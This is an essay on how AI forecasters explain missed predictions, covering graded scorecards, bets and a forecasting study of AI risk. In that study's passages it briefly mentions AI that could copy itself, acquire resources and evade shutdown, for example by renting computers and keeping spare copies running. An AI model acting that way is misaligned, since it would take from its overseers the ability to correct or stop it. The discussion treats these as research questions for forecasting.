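Evidence can also show that a particular test is too narrow. RE-Bench tests AI systems on seven machine-learning problems, with a score of 1 representing a level set by human experts. The best score in 2025, based on five of the problems, was 1.13, almost exactly what the forecasters in Epoch AI's review had expected. Epoch AI still warned against concluding that AI could automate AI research, because the problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real projects can involve millions of lines of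 code and many tasks at once. This is a fair reason for wanting a harder test, and Epoch AI wasn't using it to excuse a failed prediction, since the forecast was accurate.

A skeptic can move to a harder test and still learn from the result of the first. The AI researcher François Chollet created ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on it, far above earlier models. Chollet called this a breakthrough but said it was not AGI, and a harder version of the test followed in March 2025. He also set a stopping point, saying that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) reports that by September 2025 he was saying his timelines had shortened.

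Other skeptics can keep the same label while their forecasts change greatly. In the February 2026 interview with Amodei, Patel contrasted Amodei's expectations with those of someone who thinks human-like AI will arrive by 2035. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast with Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, observes that ten years now counts as a long time. Someone who expected such AI around 2060 when the tournament ended and expects it around 2035 today may have been a skeptic throughout, but their forecast is now 25 years earlier.

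## How often each defense appears among AI forecasters

Nobody appears to have published a study that collects AI forecasters' explanations of their missed predictions and sorts them by type, so we can't say how often forecasters use each defense. Famous cases such as Geoffrey Hinton's and Dario Amodei's don't help much, because people noticed them partly because of the explanations the forecasters gave.

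Several groups have kept lists of AI predictions and their outcomes. Most contain no explanations, but one gives a short reason for every grade, which is enough to test a method of counting defenses. The count covers only one team of forecasters, so it doesn't show how common each defense is across the field.

### Lists without explanations

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the date given a 50% probability if the forecaster gave probabilities.

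Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and most of those were made before the funding slumps of the 1980s and 1990s. The database doesn't record how sure those forecasters were or what they said afterward.

About a third of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. This pattern doesn't establish that forecasters used the off-on-timing defense, because it can arise without anyone moving a date. For example, one researcher could say in 1970 that AI is 20 years away, and another could say the same in 1990. Identifying forecasters who moved their dates would require following the same people over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still cites the pattern but cautions that it comes from a limited dataset.

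Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces this finding to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded what each prediction was based on, and one entry was "expert authority." Armstrong and Sotala had apparently counted the 62 predictions with that entry as expert and the other 33 as non-expert. An AI researcher who argued from a model would therefore have counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on experts could have counted as an expert. At least five people were in both groups, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

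Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake, and Armstrong redid the comparison by occupation. People working on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. So the groups may differ after all, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse.

A newer list, Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), has 44 statements by 30 people, all with deadlines that Keenable judged to have passed by August 28, 2026. The list is unsigned, and some of its sources are weak. It too records outcomes but not explanations. Elon Musk made six of the 44 statements, or 14%. Another version of the list keeps one statement for each of 29 people, which reduces each person's share to about 3%. If Musk tended to favor one defense, the choice of version alone could noticeably change how common that defense seemed.

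Only two of the 44 statements were too pessimistic. A list of missed deadlines is bound to consist mostly of optimists, so this count doesn't show that AI forecasters are nearly always too optimistic. Someone who thought in 2022 that an AI gold medal at the mathematics olympiad was decades away was badly wrong, but had set no deadline that could be missed.

### What partial credit does to a record

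The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, which its team grades in the following edition. The team has graded 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partial and 23 as misses.

The team gives a partial grade when a prediction had the right direction but failed a specific condition, for example because the event was smaller than predicted or a different company was responsible. Partial grades therefore often go to near misses, and the record looks better or worse depending on how much credit they get.

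| Credit for a partial | All 69 predictions | The ten made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 20% |
| Half | 57% | 45% |
| Full | 67% | 70% |

The team publishes both the 48% and the 57%. The difference matters most for the 2025 predictions, because five of the ten got a partial grade. When those predictions came out, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro estimated that about 3.1 of them would come true, according to *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025), a review on the forum LessWrong. The team's score is 2 counting only full hits, and rises above that estimate to 4.5 if each partial counts as half.

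Not all the predictions graded "partial" were near misses. One of the 2025 predictions was that opposition to data centers would sway some of the November 2026 elections. The team had to grade it before anyone had voted, so "unresolved" would have been more accurate than "partial."

Some of the full hits were near misses too. The team's scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), counts as a hit a 2021 prediction that a small image-recognition model would match the best existing one with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its evidence is a Google model that "almost matched" the best one, with 89.53% accuracy against 90.88%, and had about a fifth of the parameters instead of a tenth.

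Another hit depended on a change of wording. In 2023, the team predicted that a large AI company would acquire a company making chips for running AI models. The 2024 report broadened this to "acquires or builds," as a note on the scorecard discloses, and the evidence for the hit is mainly that large companies were building their own chips. The change conflicts with the team's statement that it never edits a prediction after publication.

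A third prediction generously scored as a hit was that agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) would use transformers, the design behind today's language models, to beat humans in large and rich games. The scorecard cites two systems that "make progress in this direction." According to the original slide, reproduced in State of AI Report's *LEKTsIYa 8 State of the art AI* (2022), one of them was not trained with reinforcement learning. The other played Atari games, which are fairly simple.

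If those three hits were counted as misses, the rate of full hits would fall from 48% to 43%. Other readers have thought the team graded itself too strictly. In the LessWrong review, the policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says the team could have given itself seven or eight out of ten for its 2024 predictions instead of five.

### A way of coding the misses

Anyone counting defenses needs rules for what to count. These four are strict enough for two people to apply separately and then compare their results:

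1. Each missed prediction gets one row, and a prediction with several conditions still counts as one.
2. The coder uses the forecaster's first public explanation after the deadline and ignores later ones.
3. The coder goes by what the forecaster wrote, without guessing at motives, and picks the main defense if there are several.
4. If the forecaster says nothing in public within a year, the coder records silence.

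Comments on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a volunteer effort to grade Kurzweil's predictions, show why the first rule matters. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The project counted these as two predictions, and one grader marked the first false and the second true. That gave him one hit out of two, where the first rule would have given him a single miss.

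The categories have to include responses that are not defenses, such as concessions. A forecaster who writes only "Did not happen" has admitted the miss but hasn't said whether the view behind it has changed, so that response needs its own category.

The State of AI scorecard gives a one-line reason for each of its 23 misses. The results below come from coding those reasons in two ways. Under the strict reading, a defense counts only if the line clearly states it. Under the generous reading, any line with "yet" counts as a claim about timing, and a line without "yet" counts as a close call if it mentions progress toward the outcome.

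| Response | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Off on timing | 1 | 8 |
| Close call | 0 | 4 |
| Outside shock | 0 | 0 |
| Conditions were not met | 0 | 0 |
| The prediction prevented itself | 0 | 0 |
| Changed milestone, status or measure | 0 | 0 |
| Unpredictable world, right mistake or unlikely outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Concession | 0 | 0 |
| Admitted the miss and said no more | 22 | 11 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 |

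The one clear defense is of a 2023 prediction that some group would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. A year later, the team wrote, "Not quite yet — let's give it another year." In its 2026 audit, the team says that events later overtook the prediction, but doesn't say whether the extra year was enough.

The share of misses with any defense is 1 in 23 on a strict reading and 12 in 23 on a loose one, which counts a few short words such as "not yet" as a defense. The strict reading seems closer to the truth, since "not yet" is also an ordinary way to say that something hasn't happened. On either reading, timing is the most common defense, and nobody on the team blamed a shock or claimed that a warning had prevented the outcome.

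The word "yet" may also reflect who wrote the slides each year. It appears in all three misses from the 2023 predictions, while all four from 2018 are marked "Did not happen."

#### Doubtful cases

The four possible close calls are especially uncertain. For example, one prediction was that some chip startup would shut down or sell itself cheaply, and the team wrote that there had been "markdowns, but no major shutdowns or depressed acquisitions." The team may have meant that the prediction nearly came true, or may have just been describing what happened.

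The State of AI Report team predicted in 2024 that Apple's research would speed up the trend toward AI that runs on personal devices. Its first explanation was that Apple had shipped such a product but its research hadn't driven the trend. *Why We Were Wrong About Apple* later called this being "wrong about the protagonist, not the trend." None of Tetlock's seven defenses quite covers that. The generous count includes the first explanation as a close call, but a larger study might benefit from a separate category for forecasts that name the wrong actor for an event that does happen.

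Later explanations would also change other rows. The team had expected investment in humanoid robots to trail off because companies would struggle to find a market. Its first explanation reported only that investment had risen from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* says that the team gave too much weight to whether the robots would sell and too little to investors' enthusiasm. The team thus conceded that it had misjudged investors, but added that its doubts about the robots themselves "may still prove directionally right."

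In 2018 the team predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. In 2019 it wrote that this had not happened. In the 2026 audit, it used the same prediction to argue that its misses were mostly about timing, since chips were at the center of American export controls by 2022.

This is a fair defense of that prediction, but the team could make it only for predictions that eventually came true. The audit names two of them and mentions that the market value of the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML took years longer to approach the predicted level. That isn't enough to show that timing explains most of the 23 misses. Counting only first explanations excludes this hindsight, but it also excludes better explanations that took longer to work out.

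The number of misses is slightly uncertain. The 2025 LessWrong review says the team graded two of its 2024 predictions "No," but the current scorecard lists both as partial. One predicted a large investment by a foreign government in an American AI lab, and the other predicted a softening of the EU's AI Act. The reviewer may have simplified the grades, or the team may have changed them, though it says it never quietly revises a verdict. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) reported a score of five out of ten, which is consistent with either explanation because both sets of grades include five full hits.

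Counting those two as misses would bring the total number of misses to 25 and lower the success rate with half credit from 57% to 56%. The forecasting site Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) recorded five hits, the same number as on the current scorecard, so this older check gives no sign of revision.

#### Why there were so few defenses

One reason may be that the team had little theory to defend. Only five of the 23 misses were about research. Many of the others were about a particular deal, a company's market value or a government decision. Someone who wrongly expects a chip company to find a buyer can admit the mistake without changing their view of where AI is going. Tetlock's specialists, by contrast, had usually spent years defending the ideas behind their forecasts.

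The State of AI format also left little room for excuses. *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions* (Toews, 2025) gives a longer explanation for each miss. Toews, a partner at a venture capital firm, had predicted that Meta would start charging for its Llama models. He marked the prediction wrong, then described turmoil in Meta's AI group, a disappointing new model and better competition from China. A coder could classify this as an outside shock or as an account of what happened. If the State of AI team had written a paragraph about each miss, some of its 22 bare admissions might have been just as hard to classify.

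### Whose explanations are missing

The State of AI team grades every prediction it makes, so it can't leave a miss unmentioned. Brooks also made his misses harder to ignore when he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel in 2018 and promised to review them. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) was his seventh annual update, and the next one still listed the original predictions with their original dates.

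Few forecasters publicly revisit their missed predictions, and leaving out those who stay silent can greatly exaggerate how common a defense is. Suppose 100 people miss a prediction. Sixty never mention it again, 20 say that only the date was wrong, 10 blame a shock and 10 concede. A researcher who collects public explanations will find 40 and report that half of all forecasters use the timing defense, when only 20% do.

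Forecasters who don't mention a missed prediction may still be defending the belief behind it. Luu's *Futurist predictions* tracks Kurzweil's claims about when medicine will add more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year. In 2001 he expected this within ten years, and in 2016 he gave the date as 2029, so over 15 years the predicted date moved back by 18. A forecaster who publishes a new date without mentioning the old one has acted as if only the timing was wrong, but has offered no explanation to code. Such revisions are worth recording separately from complete silence.

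Luu graded well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia and found that all of them had poor records. They rarely examined their mistakes seriously, and tended to promote their next predictions by citing a few earlier ones that had come true or nearly had. Luu also compared them with more accurate predictors, mostly from outside futurism. The comparison suggests that forecasters with the most misses are among the least likely to explain them, but this is tentative because Luu chose the more accurate predictors from memory.

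Famous forecasters have less chance to stay silent about old predictions, because reporters and podcast hosts ask about them, often quoting the forecaster's own words, and the forecaster has to answer on the spot. Someone grading predictions privately can choose the wording and the standard. In one widely repeated account, Kurzweil had made 147 predictions, of which 115 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct," meaning a year or two late. Those 12 raised his score from 78% to 86%. A forecaster who counts late predictions as essentially correct no longer has to explain them as misses. When Luu checked the list of predictions cited in that account, only 7% were accurate. Neither figure is a reliable measure of Kurzweil's skill, because graders have a lot of freedom in scoring vague predictions.

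Company leaders have commercial reasons to prefer some explanations. An executive who says "it's a year late" keeps customers waiting for the product, while one who says "we misunderstood the problem" may lose them and give lawyers an admission to quote. The timing defense would therefore look more common in a sample with many chief executives, even if they believed it no more than other forecasters did. People who publish annual scorecards have the opposite incentive, because readers reward them for being hard on themselves. The LessWrong reviewer called the State of AI team's five out of ten "tough but fair" and said it made the team's grading easier to trust.

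Forecasters who concede may also stop making predictions, or reporters may stop asking them for any. Those who think the event is still coming have a reason to keep talking about it, so a researcher who studies only people making predictions today will overestimate how common they are.

### What a proper study would sample

The tally can't be compared with Tetlock's results, because his specialists rated defenses that he had listed for them, while the State of AI team chose what to write. The team might have agreed strongly with several defenses if an interviewer had suggested them, so a zero in the table doesn't mean that it would have rejected that defense.

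A tally of misses also lacks the baseline that Tetlock got from specialists who had been right, but the reasons forecasters give for their hits can partly replace it. In 2025, the State of AI team predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake its American rivals on a major leaderboard. The team graded this a hit when the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first on a web development leaderboard, but added that this wasn't overall or lasting supremacy. It hadn't qualified the "almost matched" hit from 2021 in this way.

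A better study would begin with a list of forecasts made before anyone knew the results. Researchers could draw it from old surveys, forecasting tournaments, academic papers and company announcements, so that obscure forecasters had the same chance of selection as famous ones. The list should include the probability each person gave. It should also include people who expected slow progress, because their forecasts miss when AI advances faster than they predicted.

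After the deadlines, the researchers would search for each forecaster's first public explanation and then contact everyone, including those who had said nothing. They would ask an open question first, then show a list of defenses and ask for ratings. The ratings would give figures closer to Tetlock's, and comparing them with the open answers would show how much prompting changes what forecasters say. Two coders, working separately and without knowing the forecasters' names, would classify the explanations.

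If about 20% of forecasters use a particular defense, estimating that share to within five percentage points would take about 250 misses, each by a different person. Twenty misses by Elon Musk would add much less information than twenty by different people, because someone who has blamed regulators once is likely to blame them again.

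## Commitments that make a defense checkable

Imre Lakatos proposed a standard for judging which explanations of a missed prediction are good. He thought scientists could reasonably protect the core of a research program by changing the assumptions around it, if the change led to new predictions and some of them came true. He called a program progressive if it keeps doing this, and degenerating if its supporters only adjust it to fit what has already happened.

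When astronomers proposed an unseen planet to explain Uranus's orbit, the change was progressive, because they could use it to work out where to point their telescopes. Lakatos's example of a degenerating program was Marxism. Marxists had expected the first socialist revolution to happen in the most industrialized country, but it happened in Russia. They had also expected socialist countries to have no conflicts of interest, but the Soviet Union and China became enemies. Marxists could explain these events only after they happened.

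Anyone can test a forecaster's defense by asking what it predicts that the forecaster did not already expect. Suppose an AI milestone is late and the forecaster blames a shortage of chips. If a shortage caused the delay, the price of renting chips should have risen during that time, and companies with plenty of chips should have made faster progress than the others. These facts may be months old, but they still test the defense if the forecaster didn't use them to construct it.

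Lakatos's standard doesn't specify when to give up a theory. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout suggested that all atoms were built from hydrogen, which implied that atomic weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's. Prout's idea looked wrong for decades because careful measurements kept putting chlorine's weight at about 35.5. A century later, physicists found that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37, which meant Prout had been roughly right.

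The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit rules nothing out. Lakatos accepted that people can rationally stick with a degenerating program, but insisted that they admit how badly it is doing and keep a public record of its successes and failures. A forecaster who starts that record only after a miss can choose what goes into it, so the useful commitments are those made beforehand.

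### An excuse that failed its test

In late 2022, ChatGPT got a D on Bryan Caplan's labor economics midterm. Caplan then bet Matthew Barnett, an AI trends researcher at Epoch AI, that no AI would get A's on at least five of six of his exams by January 2029. Barnett would choose the AI, which would have one attempt at each exam, and Caplan would grade them. In *AI Bet*, Caplan explained that he thought at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised. He allowed that AI might be an exception but doubted it.

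Three months later, OpenAI's GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, which was an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that the most natural explanation was that his blog post about the exam was in the model's training data, but friends who knew the field told him it wasn't.

The excuse that GPT-4 had only memorized the answers could be tested, because if it were true, GPT-4 should have done much worse on an exam it had never seen. Caplan gave it a new exam and reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90, when 50 was enough for an A.

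Caplan had already announced that he was changing his mind, almost six years before the bet was due to end. He could keep his general rule about new technologies, since a 95% failure rate leaves room for some successes, but he had to revise his belief that AI was probably not one of them.

Barnett reports in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that he graded the original exam himself, trying to be as strict as Caplan, and also gave GPT-4 an A. But the margin wasn't large, and he was not yet sure that GPT-4 could get the five A's out of six that the bet required.

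### Rules that let the loser concede

Another of Caplan's bets, from 2011, depended on a numbered table in the official US education statistics. In Econlib's *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan*, the loser describes how he worked out before Caplan did that he had lost, because Caplan had forgotten the exact end date. The loser could check the result himself because the source of the numbers was fixed in advance.

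Barnett has also been on the losing side of an argument, when he and Tamay Besiroglu offered an even-odds bet that AI would take longer than many people expected. The terms appear in *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. They would win if no more than one of several milestones arrived before 2026. The milestones included scores above 80% on every task in the MMLU benchmark and above 90% on the MATH benchmark, and a training run on hardware worth $1 billion.

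On the same Manifold question, one of the two later gave two reasons for his mistake. His AI timelines had been "simply too long," and he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. If he had extended existing trends, he would have seen that he and his partner were likely to lose unless progress slowed down a lot. This explanation is more useful than only admitting the mistake, because it identifies a belief to change and a step to add before the next bet.

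Forecasters can also list in advance the events that would excuse a miss. The list is most useful if it limits how much each event can excuse. For example, a forecaster might write that a legal ban on large training runs will extend the forecast's deadline by the length of the ban, and that a fall in investment won't extend it at all. Nobody appears to have tested whether such lists make forecasters more accurate, but the lists at least show readers which excuses the forecaster thought of only after the deadline.

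### Kurzweil's grades

Caplan gave GPT-4 an A even though a lower grade would have suited him better. Forecasters often grade their own predictions more generously, and Ray Kurzweil's predictions show how large the difference can be. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of them, mostly for 2009, and marked 17 as partly correct and only 3 as wrong. Volunteers for the *Assessing Kurzweil* project graded the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and volunteers later graded its predictions for 2019.

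| Predictions for | Graded by | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2% |
| 2009 | Volunteers | just over 40% | just over 40% |
| 2019 | Volunteers | about a quarter | about two-thirds |

The volunteers and Kurzweil divided the book into predictions differently, so the percentages aren't exactly comparable. That could explain a modest gap, but hardly the difference between 2% wrong and more than 40%. The volunteers weren't neutral, though, since they came mainly from an online forum whose members had strong opinions about AI. They also sometimes disagreed about the same prediction.

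A panel is harder to dismiss when both sides have helped to choose it. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues planned to settle any dispute about one policy question with a panel made up of equal numbers of judges recommended by each camp. Another question asked whether researchers would find a solution in principle to the problem of aligning AI with human goals, and there the people most worried about AI would choose the judges. A "yes" might therefore reveal more about the judges' opinions than about AI.

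### Saying what would change your mind

Tetlock was one of the researchers on the study, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Its 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended many of these concerned participants.

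The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. Their main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Nearly all the cruxes would have an answer by 2030. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones.

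At the start, the median estimate of the risk was 25% among the concerned and 0.1% among the skeptics. The table gives each group's median answers to five of the questions, with the concerned group's first in each cell.

| What might happen by 2030 | Chance of it happening | Risk estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
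| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% |

The METR question was one of the few that mattered to both sides. Skeptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated, and concerned forecasters would be reassured if several more years passed without them. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

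Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Skeptics would hardly react if alignment researchers became less worried, but would raise their estimates tenfold if superforecasters became alarmed. Participants probably meant that whatever persuaded people whose reasoning they trusted would persuade them too, not that they would simply copy their peers.

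One question in the table is now answered, or very nearly. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several proof-checking programs. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, which were on the study's list. A panel would still have to agree that the AI supplied key parts of the solution.

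Both groups had thought this unlikely, and the skeptics' forecast was the better of the two. But both had said it would barely change their estimates of the risk. The concerned group's median risk estimate was slightly lower if AI solved such a problem (20%) than if it did not (about 24%). So a participant who gave answers like these can't present the proof as strong evidence about extinction without explaining what has changed since 2023. The proof could still be a good reason to expect advanced AI sooner.

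### Why so few minds changed

By the end of the study, the skeptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4, which was unrelated to the skeptics' arguments.

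Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle. In a survey afterward, each group's summary of its opponents' best arguments closely matched what the opponents had written. The two sides also agreed about some large questions. The median forecast in each group was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics expected this by 2450. If the skeptics are right about that date, little that happens by 2030 could show it.

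There is also a mathematical limit on how much a skeptic can expect to change their mind. If a person is consistent, their estimate today equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of moving to 1%, because 0.10 × 1% is already 0.1%. A skeptic who thought that move was more likely should have started with a higher estimate.

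Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the remaining disagreement to how the two groups reason about anything new. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group gave more weight to theory and started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. A single result about AI can't show which way of reasoning is better, but a long record of forecasts might.

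The participants' statements about what would change their minds were also unreliable. When the concerned group spent ten minutes considering two increasingly deadly disasters caused by AI before 2030, their median estimate of the risk if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate if the disasters never happened. Some may have thought a disaster would frighten governments into acting. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

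The concerned forecasters also misjudged how they would react to politics. They expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet growing political attention was the most common reason they gave for lowering those estimates. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research had begun to seem more likely. A written statement of what would change a forecaster's mind is therefore provisional, but without one, nobody would have noticed this inconsistency.

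Ambiguous wording in a question can also let forecasters avoid admitting a miss. Evading shutdown "in the wild" could require only that an AI rent computers from several companies and keep spare copies running, or it could require breaking into well-guarded data centers, which is much harder. After a borderline result, a skeptic could insist on the second meaning and a concerned participant on the first.

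The study was small, and the organizers chose participants because they disagreed. But scholars who work with their opponents on other subjects also tend to keep their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of such scholars in which about 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said there was no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One respondent said the joint research had shown when each side's intuition held. By Lakatos's standard, that is progress if the scholars can now predict which side will be right in a new case.

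### Small changes and frequent ones

A forecaster who revises an estimate regularly has less to explain at the deadline. Someone who gave a milestone an 80% chance in January and 10% in November has acknowledged most of the miss before it happens. The dated revisions also let others check which news the forecaster was responding to.

Frequent revision is also associated with accuracy. In one analysis, Atanasov and colleagues divided 515 volunteers from the geopolitical forecasting tournament into four groups by how often and how much they changed their forecasts. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions earns 0.5.

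| Typical changes | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.29 |
| Large and frequent | 0.37 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.39 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.43 |

"Frequent" is relative here, because the average volunteer made only two forecasts per question, including the first. The superforecasters, whom the researchers analyzed separately, made about five, and their typical update was 11 percentage points, compared with 20 for the average volunteer.

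People who revised their forecasts often were no more accurate than others at first, but their final forecasts were much more accurate. They also read more news. People who re-entered the same number tended to be slightly less accurate, so regular reviews help only if the forecaster is willing to change the forecast.

Small changes were mostly a sign of a good first forecast, so forecasters shouldn't make their changes smaller on purpose. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every change reduced by 30%, the final scores worsened by up to 4%. Making the changes 20% to 30% larger improved the scores very slightly.

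Half the tournament's questions closed within about 81 days, and news about them mostly arrived gradually. Forecasts about AI can run for decades, and a single new model may justify a large revision, as GPT-4 did for Caplan.

### What strict commitments cost

A forecaster who expects ridicule after a miss can avoid it by staying vague or by predicting only what is nearly certain. Either choice deprives others of early warnings about unlikely but serious dangers. The organizers of the AI-risk study reduced this pressure by using aliases in their report, which let participants give speculative numbers without risking their reputations. But the aliases also prevent readers from holding a particular person to those numbers in 2030.

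Bets can also make people more stubborn. The economist Tyler Cowen lost a bet with Caplan about unemployment, which readers discussed under a post by Caplan (2016). One reader took Cowen's complaint to be that a bet locks people into a position for years, because they feel inconsistent if they change their minds after staking money. Another pointed out that the bet made sense for Cowen as long as he thought his chance of winning was above 9%. A bet at those odds can be a good one even when the bettor expects to lose, but spectators may remember only who lost.

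Committing to the wrong milestone can distract from the belief that matters. In the AI-risk study, the answers to six questions, including the one about economic growth, would not have changed the median estimate in either group. These questions were easier to settle than one about AI's goals, but a forecaster could get all six right without learning much about the risk.

Strict deadlines can be harsh on people who were nearly right. In 2008 Caplan bet the conservative commentator Mark Steyn $100 that no EU country with more than 10 million people would officially leave before January 1, 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 and left on January 31, 2020. Steyn missed by 31 days in a bet that ran for more than a decade, so he had a very strong timing defense. In *Steyn on Our EU Bet*, Caplan praised him for admitting the loss without claiming he had really won.

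The agreed rule settled who owed the $100, but not who had understood the EU better. It would have been of little use if Steyn could have reopened it. Caplan won, but he had more reason than Steyn to revise his view, because a large country had voted to leave the EU and was about to do so.
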